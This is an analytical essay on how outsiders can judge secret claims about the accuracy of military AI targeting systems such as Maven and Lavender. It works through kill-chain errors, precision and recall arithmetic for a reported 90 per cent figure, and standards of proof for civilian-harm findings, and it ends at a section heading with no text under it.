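# Judging secret or unverifiable claims about the accuracy of AI systems in war

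## Wartime claims about AI accuracy and why outsiders cannot check them

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift surveillance data, pick out vehicles, buildings and people in it, and suggest what to attack. American forces have had such software in the field since 2017, and Israel first used one of its best-known systems in an operation in 2021. Officials in both countries say such systems make targeting more accurate, but neither government has released enough data for outsiders to check this.

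The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) makes the broadest claim. It told the *Washington Post*, in an investigation that the NZ Herald republished, that its tools have "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". On its website, the IDF (2024) also says the tools make intelligence analysis "more informed and precise, and less prone to errors", but it gives no error rate with or without them.

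American officials make a similar case for Maven, the US military's AI targeting programme. In a *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee, Cameron Stanley (2026), who heads the Pentagon's digital and AI office, said that advanced AI can sift vast datasets "faster, and often more accurately, than any analyst alone". He gave no accuracy figure either. The White House had gone further in April. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it claimed that all of the more than 13,000 targets US forces struck in the first 38 days of the war were legitimate military ones, while the *New York Times* and other outlets reported that civilian facilities had been destroyed.

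### Three kinds of claim

These statements make three kinds of claim. A component claim is about how well one piece of software does one job, such as recognising a tank in a drone image. A process claim is that the analysts, lawyers, commanders and software together choose valid targets. An outcome claim is about the consequences, usually that fewer civilians die than would have died otherwise. Stanley's sentence is a component claim that includes a comparison. The White House made a process claim, and the IDF made both a process claim and an outcome claim in one sentence to the *Post*.

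A claim that an AI system detects objects accurately can be true even when a claim about the people attacked is false. In October 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi at Barisha in Syria, Maven's software picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that the attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but a score for vehicle detection could not settle the dispute over who was inside.

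Similarly, a guided bomb can land exactly where the crew aimed it and still kill people far outside the target, as Noah Sylvia points out in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a 2024 commentary for RUSI, the London defence institute.

The number of strikes also complicates claims about outcomes. Suppose a system halved the civilian deaths per strike but let a military strike ten times as often. Total deaths would rise fivefold, so the system's defenders could correctly cite the lower deaths per strike while its critics correctly cited the higher total. A tenfold increase is plausible. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before Maven existed.

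Much of the evidence that officials and vendors offer for AI targeting concerns output rather than accuracy. Shyam Sankar, technology chief of Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, called Iran the first large operation that AI made "substantially more productive", in an interview quoted in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). The most striking public measure that CSIS found also concerns productivity. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS adds that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the difference in staff numbers does not measure rigour.

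### Decision support, Maven and Lavender

A decision-support system is software that processes data and gives suggestions or rankings to the people who formally decide. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace such systems back to the 1970s. Early systems used elaborate decision trees, while developers now train newer ones on large amounts of data. Wood and colleagues distinguish software that prepares intelligence, for instance by translating intercepted calls, from software that nominates targets. Both can make the same mistakes, but a nomination comes much closer to the decision to kill and makes it easier for the people in charge to hand that decision over to the software.

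Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to use computer vision (software that recognises objects in images) to watch drone footage, because analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching it themselves. Google worked on the project but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over, and the Maven Smart System grew out of the work. CSIS describes a system that merges many data feeds on one map (179 of them in 2024 at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East) and draws yellow boxes around objects that its models have labelled as potential targets. The user selects one, compares the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack, and watches the result, all within the platform. In late 2024 the system gained a large language model, Anthropic's Claude.

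Accounts differ on what Lavender, an Israeli system, is. People familiar with it told the *Post* (in the NZ Herald text) that the IDF developed it in 2020 and that it gives each person a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise the score, as can frequent changes of address and phone number. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, which first reported on Lavender, put its misidentification rate at about 10 per cent, which is the source of the often-quoted 90 per cent accuracy figure. A companion system, Habsora or "the Gospel", suggests buildings, tunnels and other physical targets.

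The IDF rejects this description. In its reply to the *Guardian*, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denies that the military uses any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. Nearly everything else in public about Lavender, as Wood and colleagues note, comes from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Because of this dispute, outsiders cannot be sure which figure to ask for, since a scoring system has an error rate of its own, at least in principle, while a database has only the errors in what people put into it.

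### From sensor to strike

Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the steps from detecting a target to assessing the result. Sylvia's commentary for RUSI traces these steps for air strikes in Gaza, and errors can occur at every one.

Cameras, radars and phone intercepts produce far more material than people can read, so software filters it. Analysts may never see what the software drops, and it passes on whatever it mislabels. Language is a known source of error. Former Israeli military leaders told the *Post* that an internal audit had found systems failing on key Arabic slang. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, described a model that confused a word for "payment" with "payload", which put people on a target list until somebody caught the mistake. The data can also be old, which appears to have led US forces to strike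 a school in Minab, Iran, according to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*.

The next step is identification. Models usually produce a likelihood, so somebody has to choose the threshold above which a match counts. A lower threshold produces more targets and more mistakes. Corroboration is supposed to catch the mistakes, and the IDF's written rules require an analyst to examine every suggestion independently. Two people told the *Post* that at the start of the Gaza war, the military cut the human-derived intelligence needed to validate a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any corroboration.

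Planners then choose a weapon and a moment and estimate how many bystanders will die. In Gaza, according to the same investigation, software made that estimate from drone footage and from phones pinging cell towers, so its quality depended partly on people having working phones. A commander then approves or refuses the strike. The value of this last check depends on time and information. Sources told the *Post* that vetting a recommendation took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes an Israeli source who spent 20 seconds per target. A former official said that senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation had come from an algorithm or from a human source.

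Battle damage assessment is the military's own estimate, made after a strike, of what it hit and whom it killed. Sylvia stresses that the models are also corrected this way, and that without it they repeat their errors and may get worse as conditions change. He cites +972's report that the IDF stopped doing damage assessments for strikes on junior militants.

Khlaaf argues that systems chained together in this way pass their flaws from one to the next. If each of four steps were right 95% of the time, independently, and nobody corrected any errors along the way, the whole chain would be right about 81% of the time. But people do correct errors, which is the core of the IDF's defence. A component's score therefore doesn't determine the accuracy of the whole process, which could be higher or lower.

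### Why checking fails

Anyone testing these claims would first need to know which strikes involved AI. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, the version of his article that the monitoring group Airwars published, notes that the US still classifies the number of its strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms aided. The military itself may not know. In February 2024 US forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that machine learning had helped find them. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. When Airwars and the *Independent* asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it was used anywhere in the targeting process, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was among those the technology officer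 had described.

Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and reports that they have not examined the technology used to choose targets. The Pentagon could close this gap in its records by labelling strike files where AI was used. The US agency that then ran Maven's computer vision already had a standard label for its AI-generated intelligence products. For now, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) quotes Shabibi as judging it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. In Iran, by contrast, Maven supported nearly all of some 13,500 US strikes, according to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), so there are hardly any strikes without it to compare them with.

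Legal and commercial secrecy keeps outsiders from examining the systems themselves. In Israel it is a crime to describe military technology without government approval. Palantir's product is proprietary, and even CSIS's unusually detailed account relied on unpublished company documents. Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat the firm's marketing without further scrutiny.

Evidence from strike sites is also scarce. The Defense Post (2020) explained that few pictures come out of territory held by the armed group al-Shabaab because US and Somali troops rarely travel to strike sites there and the group harshly punishes people for owning smartphones. The Intercept (2021) reported that the US military rarely made site visits when it examined air strikes or ground raids.

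Even a full set of records might not be enough to score a system. Scoring requires comparing the system's output with the correct answers, known as ground truth, and in these wars the parties do not agree on who was a fighter. On 1 April 2018 the US military struck a vehicle near El Buur in Somalia and announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that a woman and a child were among the dead, as The Intercept (2019) reported. Until then, anyone who scored American targeting from American records would have marked the strike as free of error. In Gaza the Health Ministry's death toll does not separate civilians from combatants, and the IDF disputes the ministry's data.

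Critics face the same obstacles. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools that the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. This is a reason to distrust the tools' output, but the finding does not include an error rate. Sylvia concedes that nobody can fully judge +972's reporting without full access to the IDF's systems. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but this does not show that Maven increased it.

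### Who gains from the claims, and from the secrecy

Palantir's executives cited the 20-person targeting cell on an earnings call in late 2024 while raising their revenue forecast, The Stack reported. The following May, the Pentagon raised the ceiling on the company's Maven contract from $480 million to $1.3 billion, according to a news report on LexisNexis. In a statement to a congressional subcommittee, Stanley argued for Maven and said the necessary investments "will be significant". He has also sworn in a court declaration that AI helped US forces hit 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* confirmed that the declaration is authentic. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reported that it was meant to help block a pollution lawsuit against the data centres of xAI, one of the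 Pentagon's AI suppliers. The oath makes it less likely that the figure was invented, but a count of munitions does not measure accuracy.

Militaries have legal and political reasons as well. In its genocide case against Israel in The Hague, South Africa has questioned whether software made crucial bombing decisions. The IDF's emphasis has changed with its audience. In November 2023 it advertised that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets in Gaza. By the following summer, in answer to accusations, it was describing the Gospel and Lavender as "merely tools that help intelligence analysts". Both descriptions could be accurate, but outsiders cannot tell how heavily the analysts rely on the tools.

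Militaries have a real reason for secrecy, because an enemy who learns how a system works can learn to evade it. The Israeli military trained one algorithm to search satellite photographs for a particular fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets, and the method would stop working if Hamas changed fabrics. A militant who knew that being in a certain WhatsApp group raised his Lavender score could leave the group. Snow, dense foliage and decoys are known to hinder Maven. An independent evaluator would want a table of its errors by terrain and weather, but an enemy could use the same table to hide from it. The argument for secrecy is much weaker for other facts. It is hard to see what an adversary would gain from learning whether AI contributed to a strike two years ago, or how many of a year's strikes hit the wrong people.

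Outsiders therefore work from indirect evidence:

- the arithmetic of the claim itself, which shows what a stated accuracy rate would imply for the number of people wrongly flagged;
- official tests, where a military, an auditor or a vendor has let results out;
- leaked documents and the testimony of people who used the systems;
- reconstructions of single strikes from witnesses, imagery and official statements;
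- physical traces, such as the bomb fragments from which Amnesty International identified Chinese-made guided munitions in Sudan, an example that GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, cites;
- counts and surveys of the dead;
- comparisons of civilian deaths per strike, before and after a system arrived or between one campaign and another.

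## What a 90 per cent accuracy figure can and cannot mean

Outsiders cannot inspect Lavender, but they can work out what its reported 90 per cent accuracy would imply and what would have to be true for the figure to be correct.

The figure comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, the army at first used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had flagged. They judged that Lavender had correctly identified an "affiliation with Hamas" in 90 per cent of cases, and the army then authorised officers to adopt its lists wholesale. After that, the officers said, nobody required them to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the system had picked a particular person. The IDF denies that such a kill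 list existed.

Random sampling was a sound choice, because the result would have been worth very little if staff had picked the cases. But a sample of flagged people can only show what share of them were flagged correctly, and "accuracy" can also refer to other measures of a system.

### What the sample measured

The example in the table below uses two figures that +972 reported, a population of 2.3 million and 37,000 flagged people. It assumes that there were 40,000 fighters and that the 90 per cent figure applies to the whole list.

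| | Fighters | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 33,300 | 3,700 | 37,000 |
| Not flagged | 6,700 | 2,256,300 | 2,263,000 |
| Total | 40,000 | 2,260,000 | 2,300,000 |

Four measures follow from it:

- Precision is the share of flagged people who really are fighters: 33,300 out of 37,000, or 90 per cent.
- Recall is the share of fighters whom the system flagged: 33,300 out of 40,000, or about 83 per cent.
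- The false-positive rate is the share of everyone else whom the system flagged: 3,700 out of 2,260,000, or about 0.16 per cent.
- The base rate is the share of fighters in the whole population: 40,000 out of 2.3 million, or about 1.7 per cent.

The staff sampled only from the top row, so they measured precision alone. To estimate recall, they would also have needed a large sample of people Lavender had not flagged, because in this example only about three in every thousand of them are fighters.

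In textbooks, accuracy usually means the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly. Here that would be 99.5 per cent, which is less impressive than it sounds because software that never flagged anybody would score 98.3 per cent. A listener might also take "90 per cent accurate" to mean that the system recognises 90 per cent of fighters and clears 90 per cent of everyone else. Such a system would flag 36,000 fighters and 226,000 other people, so its precision would be about 14 per cent. The reported length of Lavender's list rules out this reading. If the length of a system's list were secret, an outsider could not tell whether one in ten of its flags was wrong or six in seven.

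The length of the list also limits how precise it can be. A list of 37,000 names can be 90 per cent precise only if Gaza had at least 33,300 fighters. If it had 30,000, a list of that length would be at most 81 per cent precise, even if it included every one of them. Anyone who accepts both reported numbers therefore also accepts that Hamas and its allies had at least 33,300 fighters.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how well the tools that American courts use to predict violent reoffending would have to perform for 90 per cent of their flags to be right. The measure is the likelihood ratio, recall divided by the false-positive rate, which is how many times more likely a system is to flag somebody it should flag than somebody it should not. Multiplying the odds that a person in the population should be flagged by this ratio gives the odds that a flag is right. With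 a base rate of 2 per cent, 90 per cent precision requires a ratio of 441, while Pollanen puts the court tools at about 2 to 6. In the Gaza example, the required ratio would be about 509.

The figure could still be right, because recognising who already belongs to an organisation should be easier than predicting who will commit a crime, and phone intercepts contain far more information about membership than an arrest record does about future violence. But a ratio about a hundred times higher than the court tools' ratios is a strong result, so it matters a great deal how the staff decided who was affiliated.

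### Sampling error

Chance alone leaves some uncertainty in the 90 per cent figure. If the sample held 300 people, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300), or about 3.4 percentage points. The true precision could plausibly lie between 87 and 93 per cent, which would mean that about 2,500 to 5,000 people on a list of 37,000 were wrongly flagged. A sample of 800 would narrow that range to about 2,900 to 4,500.

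Sampling error is the smallest problem with the figure. The margin of error covers only the chance involved in which cases were checked, and it assumes that the system has not changed since the check and that the checkers made no mistakes.

### Lower thresholds and new versions

Officers reportedly set the Lavender score at which a person became a target, and they varied it. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", under pressure from superiors who shouted for more. He said the figure of 37,000 was a peak and that the number changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative.

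Lowering a threshold normally adds people about whom the system is less sure. Suppose that the list held 20,000 names when staff checked it, of which 18,000 were right, and that a lower threshold later added 17,000 more, of which 60 per cent were right. Only 76 per cent of the full list would then be right, and it would contain 8,800 wrong names instead of the 3,700 expected at 90 per cent accuracy. These figures are invented, but there is little doubt that lowering the threshold would make the list less accurate. Noah Sylvia of RUSI warns that a low enough threshold could produce an effectively indiscriminate campaign. The odds that a listed person was a fighter were presumably higher near the top of the ranking and lower near the threshold, so a 90 per cent average does not mean that each person was 90 per cent likely to be one.

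The software may also have changed. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* reports a talk by Col. Yoav, who ran the AI centre of the signals intelligence unit 8200. He said that his unit had updated its system about 150 times during the 2021 operation in Gaza. If Lavender's developers worked at a similar pace, a score from the second week of the war would soon have applied to an old version. Frequent updates can improve a system, but only a new check would show whether they had.

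### Who counted as a correct answer

The staff tested for affiliation with Hamas, but the legal test is narrower. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the IDF says that lawful targets are members of organised armed groups, such as Hamas's military wing, and anyone taking a direct part in the fighting. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a person could be affiliated with it and meet neither condition. +972's article does not clearly separate affiliation from membership of the military wing. It reports a 90 per cent score for affiliation but describes the other 10 per cent as people who were not in the military wing at all, so it is unclear how many of the 90 per cent belonged to that wing.

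One officer called affiliation "a vague boundary". He asked whether it included someone who helped Hamas without receiving a salary, or someone who had since left. B. said that when the army used a broader definition, the system's results began to include civil defence personnel and police officers, who "don't really endanger soldiers".

If a quarter of the 33,300 names counted as correct belonged to police officers or civil defence workers who were not fighters, 24,975 fighters would remain on the list. Precision would fall from 90 to 67.5 per cent, and the number of people wrongly flagged would rise from 3,700 to just over 12,000. Nobody has published the real share. It could be much smaller than a quarter, and some police officers may also have served in the military wing. Whatever the real share, the staff could have done their check without error and reported 90 per cent.

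A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 that the team had also used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, and that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry. He worried that a system trained on civil defence workers' phone traffic would search the whole population for similar traffic and pick out more civilians.

### Checkers who see the same data

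To judge whether a flag is correct, a checker needs better evidence than the system had, such as a captured membership list or a report from a reliable human source. +972 does not report what evidence the staff used. If they looked mainly at the same intercepts and phone records the system had used, they would have tended to repeat its mistakes.

Checkers could miss errors that arise when a phone changes hands. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man". A checker who opens that phone's file might see years of contact with Hamas and mark the flag as correct. If 20 of every 100 flags were wrong and checkers caught only half of those errors, they would report 90 per cent precision when the true figure was 80 per cent.

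The sample may also have included people the army already knew to be militants, since Lavender was trained on a list of them. If known militants made up half the sample and the system was right about all of them, 90 per cent accuracy overall would mean only 80 per cent for the newly identified people, whom the army was using the system to find.

The check could also have understated the system's accuracy. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so a checker might find nothing on a real junior operative and count him as a mistake. Some cases must have been impossible to settle. If staff confirmed 80 of every 100 flags, rejected 10 and could not decide about 10, they could have reported 80 per cent by counting the undecided cases as errors, 89 per cent by leaving them out, or 90 per cent by counting them as correct.

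Whatever the accuracy was in October 2023, it probably fell as the war went on. One source said people in Gaza "change phones all the time", losing them or lending them to a friend or a wife. Human Rights Watch says the same of emergencies in general and concludes that a phone is not a reliable proxy for a person. So even with the same software, threshold and definition, the link between a record and a person would have weakened month by month.

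### Learning from a partial list

Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, used positive-unlabelled learning. It infers this from a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200. The method suits cases where developers know some members of a group but cannot confirm that anyone else is outside it. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives medical records as an example. A record lists the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, but a patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may have the disease and never have gone to a doctor.

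In the method's simplest form, developers first train a model to estimate the chance that a person with a given profile is on their list. They then divide that chance by the share of all members who are on the list. Suppose the army had 4,000 of 40,000 fighters on its list, or a tenth, and 5 per cent of people with a certain profile were on it. Dividing 5 per cent by a tenth gives a 50 per cent chance that someone with that profile is a fighter. If there were really only 20,000 fighters, the list would hold a fifth of them, and the same output would mean a 25 per cent chance. The score therefore depends on an estimate of how many fighters exist.

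The calculation assumes that everyone on the list really is a member and that the listed members are typical of the rest. Both assumptions look doubtful here. The training data reportedly included civil defence workers, and an army that had not followed junior operatives would have known mostly senior ones. A model trained on commanders may be a poor guide to a part-time fighter who lives much like his neighbours. Bekker and Davis describe it as common for the members who most resemble non-members to be the least likely to be on the list.

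Such a model is also awkward to test. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* that developers cannot calculate accuracy directly, because they have no confirmed non-members to test on. They can calculate a substitute, but it requires the base rate, which for Gaza again means knowing the number of fighters. Checking flagged people by hand is a sensible way around this, but it does not test the model's decisions about the people it did not flag.

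When the two assumptions hold, a model trained on an incomplete list will still rank people in the right order. Human Rights Watch's conclusion that the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" is therefore too harsh as a criticism of the method itself, but it is a stronger objection to this particular list.

Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help, because it adds coincidental matches as well as clues. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, wrote a book in 2021 about building a "target machine" that would draw on hundreds or thousands of traits, and advised that "the more information, and the more variety, the better". *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows the risk with a system that watches 1,000 traits and flags anyone who matches 15 or more. If an innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching each trait, the average innocent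 person matches five, but in a city of a million innocent people about 226 will reach 15 by coincidence. If the operators then double the number of traits to 2,000 and leave the cut-off at 15, the same formula gives about 83,000. These numbers are not an estimate for Lavender, because competent operators would raise the cut-off and a trained model weighs its traits instead of merely counting them.

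Innocent people also match the risk markers by coincidence more often in some groups than in others. In an example from his 2026 paper, Pollanen applies one scoring rule to two groups with the same rate of violent offending, 3 per cent. One group is more heavily policed, so an innocent person in it has a 35 per cent chance of picking up each risk marker, compared with 15 per cent in the other group. The rule's precision is 64 per cent in the lightly policed group and 11 per cent in the heavily policed one. Gaza's residents live under dense surveillance, and many of them had ordinary reasons to be in touch with people in Hamas. The officers told +972 that Lavender wrongly flagged police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a name and nickname with an operative.

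### From a correct name to a correct strike

A strike could still miss a correctly identified person, because the army also had to link him to a house and know that he was in it when the bomb fell. The last three steps of +972's investigation, which Green Social Thought republished in full, describe failures at this stage. In one case, officers understood that a target was at home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. Another source said that he had attacked houses "many times" when the target wasn't home.

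Nobody has published error rates for these steps, so the rates used here are assumptions. If the name was right 90 per cent of the time, the house was right in 90 per cent of those cases, and the man was at home in 80 per cent of the cases where both were right, then all three conditions held in about 65 per cent of strikes (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8). In about 35 strikes out of 100, the bomb would have missed its intended target or the target would not have been a fighter. Each rate has to be conditional on the earlier steps being right, because errors can cluster. A phone that has passed to somebody's brother may produce both the wrong man and the wrong house, and multiplying separately measured rates would count that strike twice. Where the army used face recognition to confirm an identity, that step had its own errors. The Lieber Institute at West Point notes that poor lighting, movement and awkward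 angles, all common in Gaza, make false matches more likely.

Bystanders are not counted in precision. One officer, A., described a typical calculation as one Hamas operative plus ten civilians in the house. Suppose that every strike killed everyone in such a house. With perfect precision, 100 strikes would kill 100 fighters and 1,000 civilians, so civilians would make up 90.9 per cent of the dead. With 90 per cent precision, the strikes would kill 90 fighters and 1,010 civilians, or 91.8 per cent. Removing every identification error would therefore lower the civilian share by less than one percentage point. This example is not an estimate of who died in Gaza, which would require counts and surveys of the dead. It shows that under a policy of bombing people in their family homes, the number of civilians whom commanders were willing to kill mattered far more than the accuracy of the list.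 Two sources put that number at up to 15 or up to 20 for each junior militant in the early weeks.

The number of bystanders was also a statistical estimate. According to the sources, software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had left. If half had left, a house of ten counted as five. This formula can be right on average and wrong about nearly every house, because families tend to leave together. Half of the houses might be empty while the other half still hold ten people, or more where relatives have moved in. B. said that the limit at one point dropped to five civilians per strike, so a house that the formula put at five would have been within it even with ten people inside. The IDF says that it assesses the expected harm for each target individually, using several methods, to get the most accurate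 estimate possible.

### Compared with what?

Some of the arguments for Lavender are serious. B. trusted a statistical mechanism far more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Everyone in his unit, including him, had lost people on 7 October, and "the machine did it coldly", he said. Grieving, exhausted analysts would plausibly have made mistakes too, and made them in one direction. But people still chose the threshold, and by B.'s own account they lowered it under pressure, so only the ranking was done coldly.

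Others say that the list was only a starting point. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who call the use of such tools "a very preliminary" part of the targeting process. If analysts later caught four out of every five wrong names, only 740 of the 3,700 wrong names would remain, and the final list would be almost 98 per cent precise. The IDF's rules require an independent examination of each target. But the officers who spoke to +972 said that for junior militants, this consisted of listening for whether the target had a male or a female voice, on the assumption that the armed groups had no women in their ranks. That check could not catch the mistake that B. called the most common, a phone that had passed from one man to another. Whether 90 per cent describes a rough draft or the final list therefore depends on what analysts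 did to check the names.

No one has published an error rate for human analysts doing the same job. Lavender halved the error rate if analysts would have been wrong about 20 per cent of junior militants, but doubled it if they would have been wrong about 5 per cent. The army could have compared the two by giving analysts the same cases without Lavender's scores and checking both sets of answers against later evidence.

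Even a good accuracy result would not account for the number of people targeted. Before the war, the army built a full case against each person it meant to kill at home, and it listed only a few dozen senior commanders. It turned to automation because analysts could not do that work for tens of thousands of people. For many people on Lavender's list, the likely alternative was therefore no strike at all, rather than a strike chosen by a human analyst. One source saw a worse alternative in the high-rises that the army destroyed for deterrence. He called the junior militants "garbage targets", but thought striking them was more ethical.

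## Standards of proof for claims about wartime harm

A standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before an investigator states a finding. Militaries, UN investigators, courts and monitoring groups often reach different answers about who died in the same strike, partly because they use different standards.

The right standard of proof depends on how much damage a false finding does compared with missing a true one. If stating a false finding does *c* times as much damage, an investigator who wants to do the least damage should state a finding only when its probability is above *c* ÷ (*c* + 1). This threshold is 50 per cent if the two mistakes are equally damaging, and about 91 per cent if a false finding is ten times as damaging.

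### From reasonable grounds to reasonable doubt

Criminal courts can imprison people, so they convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. The International Criminal Court applies a stricter standard at each stage of a case. Its judges need "reasonable grounds to believe" that the suspect committed a crime to issue an arrest warrant, "substantial grounds" to send the case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict.

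UN commissions of inquiry, which establish facts but cannot punish anyone, generally use the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe". This standard is met when a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, would persuade an ordinarily careful person that the event happened. Lawyers usually treat it as a lower standard than "more likely than not", although nobody has given it a percentage.

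The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), the instruction that governs the American military's assessments of civilian harm, sets the standard of proof at "more likely than not." Assessors can meet it without imagery. They need only have reason to believe that US forces killed civilians and no stronger reason to believe otherwise, so one believable report with nothing against it should lead to a finding of harm. Such a finding does not imply that anyone broke the law. The assessors must not have taken part in the strike, but their own commander, or someone the commander picks, approves the result or sends it back.

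Even if assessors applied the more-likely-than-not standard perfectly, their count would not be accurate. Suppose they receive ten separate allegations, each of one death and each 40 per cent likely to be true. About four people have probably died, but the assessors will confirm no deaths. If each allegation were 60 per cent likely to be true, they would confirm all ten deaths when the expected number was six. A low official total is therefore weak evidence that a military's targeting is accurate.

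Lawyers judge the attack itself by another test. They ask whether a reasonable commander would have attacked, given the information he had or could reasonably have obtained at the time. In *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026) note that this test sets no numerical threshold for certainty, and they propose some. Under their proposal, a commander would have to be 95 per cent sure that an image or intercept was authentic before a strike in a populated area, and 85 per cent sure in an uninhabited one. These thresholds do not cover whether an authentic image shows a legitimate target.

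A strike can pass the reasonable-commander test and still kill only civilians. The White House's claim that every target in Iran was legitimate could mean that commanders had good reason to believe the targets were legitimate, or that the targets really were, and only the second meaning concerns accuracy.

### The American rule in 2026

The 2023 instruction is formally still in force, and a Pentagon memo of June 2026 cites it as current. Two senior officials proposed changing it in February 2025, but the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the Secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026. Federal law requires the department to have such a policy, and the Inspector General warned that the department might not be complying with its own policy.

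Few people are left to apply the standard of proof. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, reports that the staff working on civilian harm fell from just under 200 to about two dozen, with one person left at Central Command. In April the Pentagon's policy chief proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff. Assessments of civilian harm have not stopped entirely. The Pentagon's report for 2025 confirmed 153 civilian deaths in its Yemen campaign.

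In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation for the 13,629 munitions used in Iran, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). He also said that the US had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Pentagon had abandoned its database for tracking civilian harm. Its civilian-protection centre developed an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 per cent in an Army exercise, but that figure does not show whether the assessments were correct.

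### How outside recorders work

Casualty recorders document deaths one by one. Their common rules are the *Standards for Casualty Recording*, which the organisation now called Every Casualty Counts first published in 2016. Recorders who follow them publish their definitions and methods, apply the same criteria to every side's victims, protect their sources, and keep each record open to correction. Airwars' *Methodology* reports that assessors found its approach "highly conformant" with these standards.

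Much of the evidence is online, where posts vanish and old footage circulates as new. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley released in 2020, is the main guide to handling it. Suppose that a resident posts a video of a burnt-out car after a strike:

- **Preservation.** An investigator saves the file, its web address and the time of capture, and computes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.
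- **Authentication.** The investigator looks into who posted the video, searches for earlier copies, and compares landmarks, shadows and weather with the claimed place and time.
- **Corroboration.** The investigator then looks for independent support, such as a satellite image, a hospital record or a witness. Ten accounts that repeat one post still amount to one source.

These steps let others repeat the work. How much evidence is enough still depends on the body that will use it. The steps are better at showing that a strike hit a particular car on a particular road than at showing whether the driver was a fighter.

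The Airwars *Source Library Explanatory Note* (2026) describes how researchers archive every source they can find on an incident. Other staff then estimate a range for the number of deaths, record whom the sources blame, and locate the strike if they can. The result goes through at least three rounds of review. Airwars calls a location exact only if imagery shows the strike there, so a report that names a particular school is not enough.

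### Airwars' five grades and the Gobanle strike

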